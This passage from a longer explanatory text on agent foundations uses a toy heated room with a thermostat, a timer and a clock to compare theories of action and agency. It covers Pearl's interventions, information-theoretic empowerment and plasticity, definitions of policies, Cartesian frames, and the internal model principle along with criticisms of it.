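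Pearl draws a general conclusion from cases like this: causality disappears from a model of the entire universe because interventions disappear. Scientists avoid the problem by cutting out a piece of the universe to study and treating the rest as background. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person whose hand and eye are linked by light from an object. For a scientist studying the object, the movement of the hand causes the light to change its angle, while for one studying the brain, the light causes the hand to move, so the direction of cause and effect depends on where the cut is made. The room's rule already has a direction, from the present state to the next, so influence can exist without a cut, but do(A = a) requires one.

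One way to keep everything inside the model is to include the experimenter. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) describes this as the engineering solution. The modeller adds variables for whoever acts, gives them probabilities, and works out the effect of an action by conditioning on them. For the room, this would mean a variable W that is 1 when the window is open. But the modeller has to think of every relevant action in advance. Separate probabilities for what follows action A and what follows action B don't determine what follows both together, so combinations need their own entries. A model made of separate mechanisms avoids this problem. Someone who knows the rules for the room and the heater can calculate the combined effect of an open window and a running heater, even if nobody considered either when writing the rules.

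### Acts and actions

People often use the word "action" both when making a choice and when explaining one. Pearl's *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (2013), a chapter of *Causality*, discusses the difference between actions and observations. In that book, Pearl distinguishes an act, seen from outside as the effect of its causes, from an action, seen from inside as an option. An observer can predict an act and use it as evidence of its causes. The thermostat's switching on is an act in this sense, and it is good evidence that the room is at 2 or below.

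For someone deciding what to do, this evidence is a trap. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an option x as

EU(x) = Σ P_x(y) U(y),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y, U(y) is the value of an outcome and P_x(y) is its probability if the chooser does x. Putting the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) in place of P_x(y) leads to absurd advice. People who visit doctors are more often seriously ill, so one should stay away from doctors in order to be healthy. A low barometer goes with storms, so one should push up the needle. A system that predicts the world from its own past behaviour can make the same mistake if it counts its next action as evidence.

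Pearl (2010), in *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, describes a case in which acts and actions have different outcomes. Two hundred students are assigned by lot, 100 to school A and 100 to school B. Another 200 choose their own school, and they also split evenly. At both schools, all the students who chose the school fail the final exam, but only half of those assigned by lot fail. One possible explanation is that each school neglects one of the two subjects on the exam, and students prefer the school that lets them avoid their weaker subject.

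These figures imply that Joe, a student about to choose A, would pass at B. Half of the students randomly assigned to B would have chosen B anyway, and students of that kind fail there. Only half of the group fails, so the other half, who would have chosen A, must all pass. Joe should therefore switch. But if he switches, he becomes a student who chooses B, and by the same reasoning he should have gone to A. Pearl's answer is that the figures describe students who had not seen them when they chose. If Joe bases his choice on the figures, his choice has a cause that theirs did not have, and the data may no longer apply to him. If he ignores the figures, an observer can still predict that he will fail.

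*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2014) describes a tension in the idea of an action. A variable counts as an action if one can think of it as the result of an intervention, which makes it independent of its usual causes. But the chooser's own decision process still produces the variable, and the chooser does not directly control that process. The chooser also cannot always recognise an action from statistics alone, because an independence that seems to come from an intervention may have already existed. The classification is unambiguous only if the chooser has no other explanation for the variable.

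None of this requires the thermostat to have options. A theorist can use its action channel to compare do(A = 0) with do(A = 1), but that doesn't show that anything inside the device makes the comparison. The agent structure problem concerns whether anything inside does.

### Measuring influence in bits

Influence comes in degrees, and information theory offers a way to measure it. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it can't separate a heater's influence on a room from the room's influence on a heater. In 1990 the information theorist James Massey defined a quantity with a direction. For sequences X and Y of length n, the directed information from X to Y is

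I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

The directed information from a sequence X to a sequence Y is a sum over time steps of how much the X values so far add to a prediction of the next Y when all earlier Y values are known. Massey and Massey later showed that the total mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from X to Y plus the directed information from Y to X, where the second term uses only earlier values of Y.

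Suppose again that the thermostat's loop is equally likely to start at 2 or 3. The heater setting and the next temperature are perfectly correlated and share 1 bit. But once the present temperature is known, the setting adds 0 bits about the next one, because the present temperature already determines both. If the starting temperature counts as an earlier observation, the directed information from heater to room is therefore zero at every step, and the whole bit goes from room to heater.

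This result is strange for a device whose only function is to change the temperature. With the timer, the calculation can even reverse the actual direction of influence. If the timer's cycle also starts at a random point, with the room in step with it, the record has the same probabilities, so the calculation again gives 1 bit from room to heater and none from heater to room. The shared starting point acts as a hidden common cause, and directed information calculated from a record measures prediction, regardless of how the parts are connected.

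#### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv avoided this problem in 2005 by asking what an agent's actions could do if something chose them freely. They defined empowerment as

max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ),

where Oₙ is the observation after the nth action and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions. The agent draws the sequence without looking at the observations along the way. This is a soft intervention, since a random draw replaces the device's own rule. It resembles a randomised trial, in which a coin toss decides who receives a treatment so that the patient's circumstances cannot.

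At T = 2, one-step empowerment is 1 bit. The room goes to 1 with the heater off and to 3 with it on, and choosing the setting with a fair coin makes the two temperatures equally likely. Two steps can lead to 0, 2 or 4, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Four steps can lead to any of the five temperatures, which gives the maximum of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

Later work lets the agent respond to what it observes and counts every observation, using directed information instead of mutual information. Four steps in the room then give 4 bits, because each setting has a visible effect on the next temperature. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies this version to a human who shares an environment with a robot. It uses the maximizing policy only to score the human's situation, not to predict what the human will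 do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the same point in *Empowerment* about agents that seek empowerment, which work out what effects their actions could have without having to carry those actions out.

Empowerment does not depend on the rule a device follows, so the thermostat and the timer have the same empowerment, 1 bit per step. The switch and the room determine this value, and any device controlling the same switch in that room would have it. The wall clock has zero empowerment. Empowerment therefore distinguishes the timer from the clock, which inspecting their states could not do.

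Empowerment also depends on how precisely one measures the result. The thermometer's glowing display lights 6, 2, 5, 5 or 4 segments for the digits 0 to 4, so it gives off four different amounts of heat. If someone could choose the digit freely and measure the temperature with unlimited precision, the display would have an empowerment of 2 bits, twice the heater's. With a sensor that rounds to whole degrees, it would have 0 bits. Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of how much they differ in temperature, so it reflects how little the display matters only if the model includes some noise or rounding.

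#### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure influence in the other direction, from environment to agent. They define an agent's plasticity as the largest directed information from its observations to its actions over a chosen set of environments. They generalise Massey's formula for directed information so that the observations and actions can come from different stretches of time, which lets them track an agent's plasticity as it learns. Since agents and environments are the same kind of function with observations and actions swapped, an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and vice versa. In poker, a player with more chips has more possible bets, which raises that player's empowerment and the opponent's plasticity.

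By this definition the timer has no plasticity in any room, because its observations don't affect what it does. The thermostat has none in the undisturbed room either. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, since each observation follows from the actions before it and adds no information. Opening a window on a fixed schedule would leave the thermostat's plasticity at zero, because the room would still be deterministic. But suppose that a gust cools the room from 3 to 2 with probability one half, just before the thermostat takes its reading. The thermostat heats if the gust came and stays off if it did not, so its setting carries 1 bit of information about the gust, while the timer's setting still carries 0 bits.

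Abel and colleagues also prove that there can be a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment. For one agent in one environment over one stretch of time, the two add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which can't exceed the information either sequence can carry. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse gets as much information as possible from the light but has no control over it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the light gives the mouse no new information. Across the rooms in between, the mouse's control increases as the information it receives decreases.

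This trade-off limits the influence an agent exerts under its actual policy, but not the influence it could exert under another. In the gusty room, the thermostat's setting carries 1 bit of news, and a freely chosen setting at the same moment could send 1 bit to the next temperature. The sum is 2 bits, although a binary heater setting can carry only 1. Under its actual policy, the thermostat sends nothing because its observations already fix its setting, as they would under any policy without randomness.

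Abel and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. If empowerment meant actual influence, a chess program without randomness could never be an agent, however well it played. The proposal is plausible only if empowerment means what the system could do with its outputs, which depends on which policies one allows it.

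## How policies are defined over actions

A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each available action, to the situation an agent is in. Depending on the policy, that situation may be the present state of the environment, the whole history of observations and actions, or the contents of a limited memory.

The simplest kind of policy maps each state to one action. In the room, it gives one heater setting for each of the five temperatures. The thermostat's settings from 0 to 4 degrees are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. With two choices at each of five temperatures, the room has 2⁵ = 32 such policies. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (Vidyasagar, 2023) gives the general formula of mⁿ deterministic policies for n states and m actions.

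A policy of this kind can also be random, with a probability for each action in each state, and there are infinitely many such policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the agent must draw a new action every time it returns to a state. For example, a device that tosses a coin whenever the room is at 2 may heat on one visit and not on the next. If it tosses the coin only once, at the start, and keeps to the result, it is following one of the 32 deterministic policies, chosen at random.

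Defining a policy as a map from states to actions assumes that the agent can see the state and that its rule stays the same over time. The timer's rule is not one of the 32 maps, because the timer heated at temperature 2 before someone opened the window and stayed off at the same temperature afterwards.

### Histories, memories and goals

The most general kind of policy maps histories to probabilities for the next action. Abel and colleagues define an agent this way, and Kim and Lee (2026) define policies this way in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. The timer fits this definition, since its rule is to heat whenever it has taken an even number of actions so far. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) treats an agent's behaviour as a random map from what it perceives to what it does, and requires only that future perceptions don't affect past actions. Baltieri and colleagues call a similar map the agent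 channel.

This generality makes the set of policies enormous. Over four steps, the room's five temperatures allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 sequences of readings, though most can't occur in this room. A deterministic policy assigns one of two settings to each sequence, so there are 2⁷⁸⁰ such policies, a number with 235 digits.

Often a policy gains nothing by using the history. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, by a rule that never changes, then some policy that uses only the present state does at least as well as any that uses the history. History matters when the agent can't see the whole state or doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose that in half of all rooms someone has wired the switch backwards, so that 1 means off. To keep an ordinary room at temperatures 2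 and 3, a device must output 1 at 2 and 0 at 3. In a reversed room it must do the opposite, so no single map from temperatures to settings works in both. A device that uses its history can try one setting, check whether the room warms, and then use the map that works in that room.

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a device in two layers. A learning rule maps the history to a policy, and the policy maps the state to an action. The paper uses "policy" only for the lower layer and calls the full map from histories to actions the "agent". The policy in this sense can change as the device learns, even though the full map, which is called the policy under the other definition, stays fixed.

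No physical device has its whole history available. *The Agent Function*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, therefore distinguishes the function that maps histories to commands from the controller that implements it. Like the devices in the room, a controller has one rule for updating its memory and another for issuing commands. A controller with finitely many memory states is called a finite-state controller, and the thermostat and the timer are both examples, with two states each. Limited memory can also change the behaviour. A shopping program that compares today's price with the average of the last 20 days has to store 20 prices. The textbook's simpler version stores only the average and moves it a twentieth of the way towards each new price, which is easier to build but gives slightly different averages. The textbook also distinguishes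 a command from an action, because a command may not be carried out, as when the program orders twelve rolls of toilet paper from a shop that has run out.

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an additional input. For example, a thermostat with a dial might heat whenever the temperature is at or below the dial setting g. With five temperatures and five dial settings, its table has 25 entries, each either "heat" or "don't heat", so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) deterministic policies of this type. Something outside the policy must supply the goal, but the policy doesn't have to pursue it, so a thermostat with its dial wired backwards still has a goal-conditioned policy, though a bad one.

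*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) defines a goal as a set of states. A policy solves the problem if the environment eventually reaches that set, and it also halts if the environment then stays there. The thermostat does both if the goal is a temperature of 2 or 3. If the goal is exactly 2, it solves the problem but doesn't halt. No policy could halt there, because the room's temperature changes by a degree at every step unless it is at one end of its range.

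### Multiplying a policy by an environment

If the environment is a map of the same kind, with actions and observations exchanged, the two maps together determine how likely every history is. Kim and Lee write this as a product. With π for the policy, ν for the environment and h for the history before step i, it is

P(a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) = ∏ π(aᵢ | h) × ∏ ν(oᵢ | h, aᵢ).

An unreliable thermostat follows the usual table with probability 3/4 and otherwise does the opposite. It is in the gusty room from earlier, where a temperature of 3 drops to 2 with probability 1/2 before the next reading. Starting at 2, one possible history is that the thermostat heats, reads 3, stays off and reads 2. The policy contributes 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 and the environment contributes 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so the history has probability 9/32. With an ordinary thermostat, only the policy's factor changes, from 9/16 to 1, which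 raises the probability to 1/2. Any history in which the ordinary thermostat stays off at 2 has probability zero, however the environment behaves.

When the policy looks only at the present state, the result is simpler. Vidyasagar describes a controlled process as a separate table of transition probabilities for each action. Fixing a policy merges these into a single table, so that

P(next state j | state i) = Σ π(a | i) P(j | i, a), summed over the actions a.

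This is an ordinary Markov chain. For the original room, without gusts, the tables are small enough to show in full.

| Present temperature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next, heater off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Next, heater on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Next, thermostat's policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Next, a coin toss at every step | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

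The thermostat's row takes its first three entries from the "on" row and its last two from the "off" row, and it contains no actions. A room without a heater whose temperature happened to follow the same row would be the same Markov chain. The timer has no such row, because the temperature that follows 2 depends on the timer's own state. The temperature and the timer's state together do form a Markov chain.

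### What happens with one action

If an environment has only one action, then m = 1 and the number of policies, mⁿ, is 1 for any number of states. The only policy is to take that action every time.

Agre and Horswill use such an environment, which they call a flip-flop. It has two states, 0 and 1, and one action, which switches between them. It follows the same rule as the wall clock, except that the change is called an action. If the goal is to reach 1, the only possible policy succeeds, but so would anything else connected to the flip-flop. If the one action flips two flip-flops at once, the pair can go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but never to (0, 1), and the policy again makes no difference to the outcome.

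Altair's proposal to discard the candidates that score badly cannot distinguish between candidates here, because they all produce the same run and get the same score. The filter keeps all of them or none, and those it keeps could have any internal structure.

The thermometer shows why a policy's outputs have to be the environment's actions. Its rule, m' = T, maps five temperatures to five readings. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 such maps, and each has the mathematical form of a policy. But the room's update rule doesn't take a reading as an input, so replacing one map with another doesn't change any temperature. The thermometer's rule is a response function, which describes how the device's state depends on the room. The thermometer's only policy over the room is to leave the heater off. The same rule could be a policy over a larger environment, such as one with a person who lights a fire when the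 display shows 0.

### One policy, many programs

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, but not how it works that out. Agre and Horswill stress that a policy is a theorist's construct and not a data structure in the agent's head. *Behavior versus structure*, a short page on agent foundations research, makes the same distinction with sorting programs. Given the same list, quicksort and bubblesort produce the same sorted list by different steps, and every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it.

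A planner can have the same policy in the room as a five-row table. The planner predicts the next temperature for each heater setting and picks the setting that brings the room closer to 2.5. At 2 it compares 3 with 1 and turns the heater on, and at 3 it compares 4 with 2 and leaves it off. Its choices for the five temperatures are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which is the thermostat's policy. Any score that depends only on what happens in the room is therefore the same for both. If someone reverses the switch, correcting the planner takes one change, to its model of the heater, while correcting the table means changing all five entries.

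Many programs can share a policy. For example, a finite-state controller with two memory states has an update function g and an output function k, in the notation used earlier for the thermostat. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices of g and 4 of k, which makes 4,096 controllers. In half of these, k gives the same output in both memory states, so 2,048 controllers share only two policies, always on and always off.

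In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair uses "policy" for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent, and warns readers not to bring in assumptions from reinforcement learning. Altair also needs these policies to have an internal structure that one can examine, which a bare map from inputs to actions lacks. If "policy" means only that map, behaviour can distinguish between policies but not between programs that implement the same one. The agent structure problem is about programs, so Altair needs the cap on description length to separate a planner from a table with the same policy.

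A program can appear to plan without storing a plan. Agre and Horswill's program Toast simulates a short-order cook. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, laid the table and cleaned up. It started the toast while waiting for butter to melt, and set out the cutlery while waiting for the toast. The program stores no plans and no model of the kitchen. At each step it picks something already cooking and looks up the next action for it, and if a tool is dirty it cleans one. This works because each ingredient has only one possible next step and the cook can always make a tool clean again.

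Kim and Lee give an example that covers a far wider class of environments than kitchens. AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent for such a class, keeps a weighted mixture of environment models and picks the action with the highest expected return. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, instead uses the history to predict the return of each action, picks the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. It doesn't simulate the environment or plan ahead. They prove that its performance can eventually come arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided that the true pattern of returns is among those it considers. The random actions matter because no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee to end up less than a quarter of the reward scale from the best, as Lattimore and Hutter had proved. AIQI can only be approximated on a computer, and its predictions must contain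 a good deal of information about the environment. Still, it counts against any version of the agent structure problem in which near-optimal behaviour requires a separate model for a planner to query.

### Decision variables without equations

A causal model gives each variable an equation or a probability distribution, but a model of a decision has to leave the decision variable without one. If the room's model contained both T' = T − 1 + 2a and the thermostat's rule for a, it would predict the heater setting, leaving no decision to analyse. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses models in which the decision variable has no function until an agent selects one, called the policy. The policy can depend on whatever the agent observes and on a source of randomness.

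Without a policy, the model still determines the temperature that would follow each heater setting and the probability of anything the decision doesn't affect. It doesn't determine the probability that the heater is on. Adding a policy supplies the missing equation for the heater and turns the model into an ordinary causal model, in which interventions have their usual meaning. Intervening on the heater then overrides the equation that the policy supplied.

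In a game with several agents, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether the agents set their policies before or after learning of it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use the example of a worker who may go to university and a firm that decides whether to hire the worker, knowing only whether they went. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning away a hard worker. Suppose a quarter of workers are hard-working and the firm's policy is to hire only graduates. If the state then makes everyone go to university and the firm's policy stays fixed, the firm hires everyone and loses an average of 0.75 per worker. If the firm learns of the measure before setting its policy, a degree no longer helps it identify hard workers, so it hires nobody and loses an average of only 0.25 per worker. Hammond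 and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention.

### Options as whole ways of being

All these definitions start from a list of actions, and Demski and Garrabrant had objected that real agents have no clearly defined outputs. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant tries to do without such outputs. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to every pair of an option and an environment. One can draw a frame as a matrix. Garrabrant insists in the 2020 introduction that the options are possible ways the agent can choose to be, not actions or outputs.

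Its main example is an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The matrix has two rows, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", if the agent can't see the weather, and four rows if it can.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | wet day, umbrella | dry day, umbrella |
| No umbrella | wet day, none | dry day, none |
| Umbrella only in rain | wet day, umbrella | dry day, none |
| Umbrella only in sun | wet day, none | dry day, umbrella |

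The four rows are the 2² deterministic policies for two kinds of weather and two actions. The frame does not determine which rows are basic actions and which are policies built from them. The natural choice is to treat carrying and not carrying an umbrella as basic and the last two rows as policies built from them, but one could equally take "match the rain" and "match the sun" as basic, which would make always carrying an umbrella a conditional policy.

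Control and observation can also be defined from the matrix. The agent controls a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every environment and another makes it false in every environment. With all four rows, but not with the first two alone, the agent controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. The agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its rows, it also has a row that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, as long as there is at least one possible environment.

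Choosing to heat at 2 leaves 16 of the room's 32 policies open, while choosing a policy leaves only one. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent that has made such a commitment as a subagent of the original agent, with fewer options. In a frame, the world can also depend on parts of a policy that are never used. For example, an inspector might read the thermostat's table and cut off the gas unless the entry for 0 is to heat. The undisturbed room never reaches 0, so the thermostat never uses that entry, but the entry determines whether the heater works. The room's update rule can't express this, because it takes in only the present setting.

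Because the theory starts from options, it is of little use for describing a system with only one. Garrabrant and colleagues count rows with identical outcomes as a single act, so if the possible worlds record only the room's temperatures, the thermometer's 3,125 response functions become one row. Garrabrant calls an agent with one row a powerless bystander. It controls nothing, but it counts as observing everything because it has no two different options to switch between and so meets the condition for observing trivially. The wall clock has the same single row, so by this definition it observes the temperature as well as the thermometer does.

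## A controller modelled without actions: the internal model principle

The internal model principle began as a theorem about regulators that do act on their surroundings. A regulator holds some quantity at a chosen value despite disturbances. In 1976 the control theorists Francis and Wonham proved that two conditions are necessary for a linear regulator to do this perfectly and keep doing so when the system's parameters change slightly. The regulator must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback path must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbances.

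Wonham and others later extended the principle to much wider classes of system, eventually stating it using only sets and functions. The most general version no longer contains any actions.

### What an integrator stores

A room whose temperature can take any value shows why a regulator might need such a model. Let d be the heat that the room loses at each step and u the heat from an adjustable heater, so that

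T' = T − d + u.

The target is 20 degrees, and the error is e = 20 − T. The simplest controller heats in proportion to the error, u = ke. The temperature then holds steady only when ke = d, which leaves a permanent error of d/k. With d = 1 and k = 1/2, the room stays two degrees too cold. A larger k shrinks the error but never removes it, and if k is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes the same trade-off in classical engineering, where error feedback alone needs a high gain to make the final error small.

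Engineers remove the remaining error with an integrator, a stored number c that changes in proportion to the error. Suppose that

c' = c + e/4 and u = c + e/2.

The stored number now stops changing only when the error is zero, and the room then stays at 20 degrees only if c equals the heat loss, d. So c settles at d, whatever the heat loss is. If the heater ages and delivers only 90% of its heat, c settles at a higher value and the error still goes to zero.

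The integrator models the disturbance in the limited sense that its stored number comes to follow the same rule. A constant heat loss follows d' = d, and once the error is zero, the stored number follows c' = c. If the heat loss rose and fell every day, a constant number would not be enough, and the controller would need a part that could oscillate by itself with the same period.

### The abstract theorem

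Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, carried the result over to abstract automata, which have states and an update rule but no geometry. *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984) did the same for nonlinear systems whose states vary smoothly. Harwood explains the abstract version in *The Internal Model Principle*, treating everything outside the controller as its environment. The theorem has five ingredients:

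- a set X of joint states, each of which describes the controller and its environment together;
- an update rule α from X to X;
- a map γ from X to M, the set of controller states, which picks out the controller's part of a joint state;
- a set K of good joint states, among which every controller state occurs at least once, so γ(K) = M;
- a subset L of K that the system never leaves once it is there, so α(L) ⊆ L.

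There are two further conditions, feedback structure and detectability. Feedback structure requires that if x and y are both in K and γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)). This means the controller is autonomous: while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. Detectability requires that any two different states in L eventually lead to different controller states, so that someone who knew α and γ could work out where in L the system started by watching only the controller for long enough.

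The theorem then has two conclusions. First, there is exactly one rule β from M to M such that β(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K. Second, γ is injective on L, so no two joint states in L share a controller state. As the whole system moves through the states in L, β moves the controller through the corresponding controller states.

To define β(m), take any x in K with γ(x) = m and let β(m) = γ(α(x)). Such an x exists because γ(K) = M, and by the feedback structure condition every such x gives the same value. To show that γ is injective on L, suppose that x and y in L have the same controller state. Then α(x) and α(y) also have the same controller state, and both are still in L. Repeating this shows that the controller states agree at every later step, so by detectability x and y are the same state.

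The engineer's standard diagram of a regulator explains why the feedback structure condition describes feedback, even though the controller takes no notice of its environment. Harwood admits to having read the condition about twenty times and thought it described the opposite. In the diagram, a comparison between the actual output and the desired one produces an error signal, and only this signal drives the controller. The error is zero in every good state, so the controller receives the same zero input in all of them. The integrator works this way, since its rule c' = c + e/4 reduces to c' = c when e = 0. It meets every condition of the theorem when K is the set of all joint states with zero error and L is the set of states in K where c = d.

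Harwood uses detectability as a guide to how finely to describe the environment. If two states of the environment never lead to a difference in the controller, one can merge them. Sometimes little remains after the merging. For example, the thermometer and its cold room settle into a single joint state, and the theorem then matches one state of the room with one state of the thermometer.

### The thermostat fails and the timer passes

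Let a joint state be good if the temperature is 2 or 3. The timer, one of the four devices from earlier, meets all the conditions because its state flips at every step regardless of anything else. The set L consists of the two joint states in its cycle: 2 degrees with the timer in state 0, and 3 degrees with the timer in state 1.

The thermostat does not meet the feedback structure condition, because its next state depends on the temperature even when the temperature is good. Whatever its previous state was, it goes into state 1 at 2 degrees and into state 0 at 3 degrees. It fails the condition even though it uses feedback at every step, and a device that uses no feedback meets it.

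The thermostat meets the condition if K is shrunk to the two joint states of its own cycle. Within that pair, one can infer the temperature from the thermostat's state, and so calculate its next state without looking at the room. The thermostat still reads the temperature at every step, but this doesn't violate the condition, which concerns only what one can calculate from the controller's state.

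Real regulators often resemble the thermostat in this respect. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that a controller which keeps a noisy system within some margin of its target must keep reacting to the noise, so it is not autonomous even in good states. Harwood adds that the error in many control systems becomes small but never reaches zero.

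### Where the actions went

Engineers usually divide the system into three parts instead of two. The exosystem is the source of the disturbances or of the signal to follow, and the plant is the thing under control. Baltieri and colleagues write one step of the whole system in a form equivalent to

e' = F(e)

p' = G(p, e, c)

c' = H(c, p),

where e, from here on, is the state of the exosystem, p that of the plant and c that of the controller. For a heated building, these might be the weather, the indoor temperature and the state of the heating controller.

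The controller's state appears in G, so the controller influences the plant. But the model has no separate set of possible outputs, so it doesn't allow the controller to produce a different output in the same state. A theorist could still put another value of c into G and work out what the building would do. The theorem doesn't use such comparisons, because it deals with one fixed controller and one fixed run from each starting point.

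Neither p nor c appears in F, so the controller cannot affect the weather. Yet in Wonham's version of the theorem, the controller models the weather. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant together to an "attentive but passive audience".

The abstract version does not even require the controller to influence the plant, since α may update the two halves of the joint state separately. Harwood notes that if the controller acted differently in the same joint state, describing this would require a different α.

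A stronger theorem in Wonham's 2018 note comes closer to covering alternatives. It derives the feedback structure from the requirement that regulation stay perfect when the parameters of the exosystem, the plant and the controller change. Wonham assumes that changing the exosystem's and plant's parameters can put those two systems into any of their states without changing the controller's present or next state. The controller's next state can then depend only on its present one. These parameter changes resemble interventions because they come from outside the dynamics. But they move the system from one well-regulated run to another, and they don't show what would happen if the controller's output were different.

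### Two clocks

Harwood illustrates the problem with a clock in Aberystwyth and a clock in Brighton. Suppose each shows the hour on a twelve-hour face. They have 144 joint states, and in 12 of these both clocks show the same hour. Let K and L both be the set of those 12 states, and let the Aberystwyth clock be the controller.

The clocks meet every condition. If they agree now, they agree an hour later. The Aberystwyth clock's next position depends only on its present one, and its position determines the joint state. The theorem therefore implies that the Aberystwyth clock contains a model of the Brighton clock and, by the same argument, vice versa. If someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock or breaks it, the Aberystwyth clock is unaffected.

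The theorem's conditions are supposed to pick out controllers, but they do not exclude either clock, even if nobody would call it a controller. They also do not exclude the wall clock from earlier if it hangs in the timer's room. If we count the timer as part of the room, the wall clock contains a model of the room's temperature cycle, although it has no connection to the heater or the thermometer.

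### The rock on the beach

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues more generally that the principle's definition of a model is too permissive to support the claim that an agent needs a model of the world to behave optimally. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have cited the principle, together with an older theorem by Conant and Ashby, as proof of that claim.

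Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The controller is the spring, and the exosystem is the height of the ground under the front wheel and how much that height is about to change. A state is good when the ground is level. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match those of the ground one to one. If the changes in height halve at every step and eventually stop, all the conditions hold. But the spring carries information about the ground only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment, so nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to simulate the terrain ahead.

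One could exclude the spring by requiring that the environment have no effect on the controller in good states. Thobani's second counterexample meets this stricter requirement too. Waves reach a beach at regular intervals and alternate between high and low. A radioactive rock lies on the beach. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock's radioactivity declines predictably, so in principle it shows how much time has passed. In a simplified version by Harwood, with one wave an hour, all that matters is whether the number of hours is even or odd. The rock's location and its radioactivity then determine the present wave:

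| Location of the rock | Wave at an even hour | Wave at an odd hour |
|---|---|---|
| Up the beach | high | low |
| On the seabed | low | high |

The rock has four states and the waves have two, so Thobani merges the rock states that go with the same wave to make the match one to one. "Up the beach at an even hour" and "on the seabed at an odd hour" become a single state, as do the other two. The rock then has one state for a high wave and one for a low wave, and alternates between them in time with the waves. The abstract theorem applies even without the merging, because its joint states already include the rock.

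The construction works for any deterministic environment. The system needs only a clock that never repeats a state and a part that permanently records how the environment started. Many systems have both, or something close enough.

Thobani gives two reasons why the rock has no real model of the waves. The first is that nothing uses the match between the rock and the waves. The second is that, with a clock that never repeats, each merged state is an endless list of combinations of radioactivity and location that share only the wave they occur with. One would therefore generally have to look at the sea to identify the rock's merged state.

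Thobani suggests that an agent has a genuine model only if it uses variables in the model to predict variables in the world, in a way that helps explain its success at some task. This requirement makes outputs relevant again, at least for a model that guides a controller. A prediction can contribute to a controller's success only if a different prediction would have led the controller to act differently, and acting differently would have affected its success.

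### What the theorem leaves out

In L, the thermostat and the timer have the same two states and follow the same rule, β(m) = 1 − m, so by the theorem's standard they contain the same model. But when the window opens and the temperature drops to 1, only the thermostat brings the room back to its old cycle. The drop takes the system out of L, where the theorem doesn't apply, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a controller that recovers from a disturbance from one that doesn't.

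The theorem also doesn't explain how a system gets from bad states to good ones. Wonham's 2018 version assumes that the system ends up in L from every starting point, but this assumes that steering succeeds, and the proof above doesn't use it. Harwood argues that a controller that steers the world out of bad states would need information about those states too, but the theorem guarantees a match only within L. It also ranks states only by whether they are in K.

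Randomness is a harder problem, because the update rule α allows only one next state. Suppose that gusts of wind cool a room, and a coin toss decides whether each gust comes. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences of gusts, but a deterministic autonomous device that started in a given state has done the same thing in all of them. To track the gusts, a device has to measure something that they affect. The feedback structure condition, which produces the match in the theorem, forbids this in good states.

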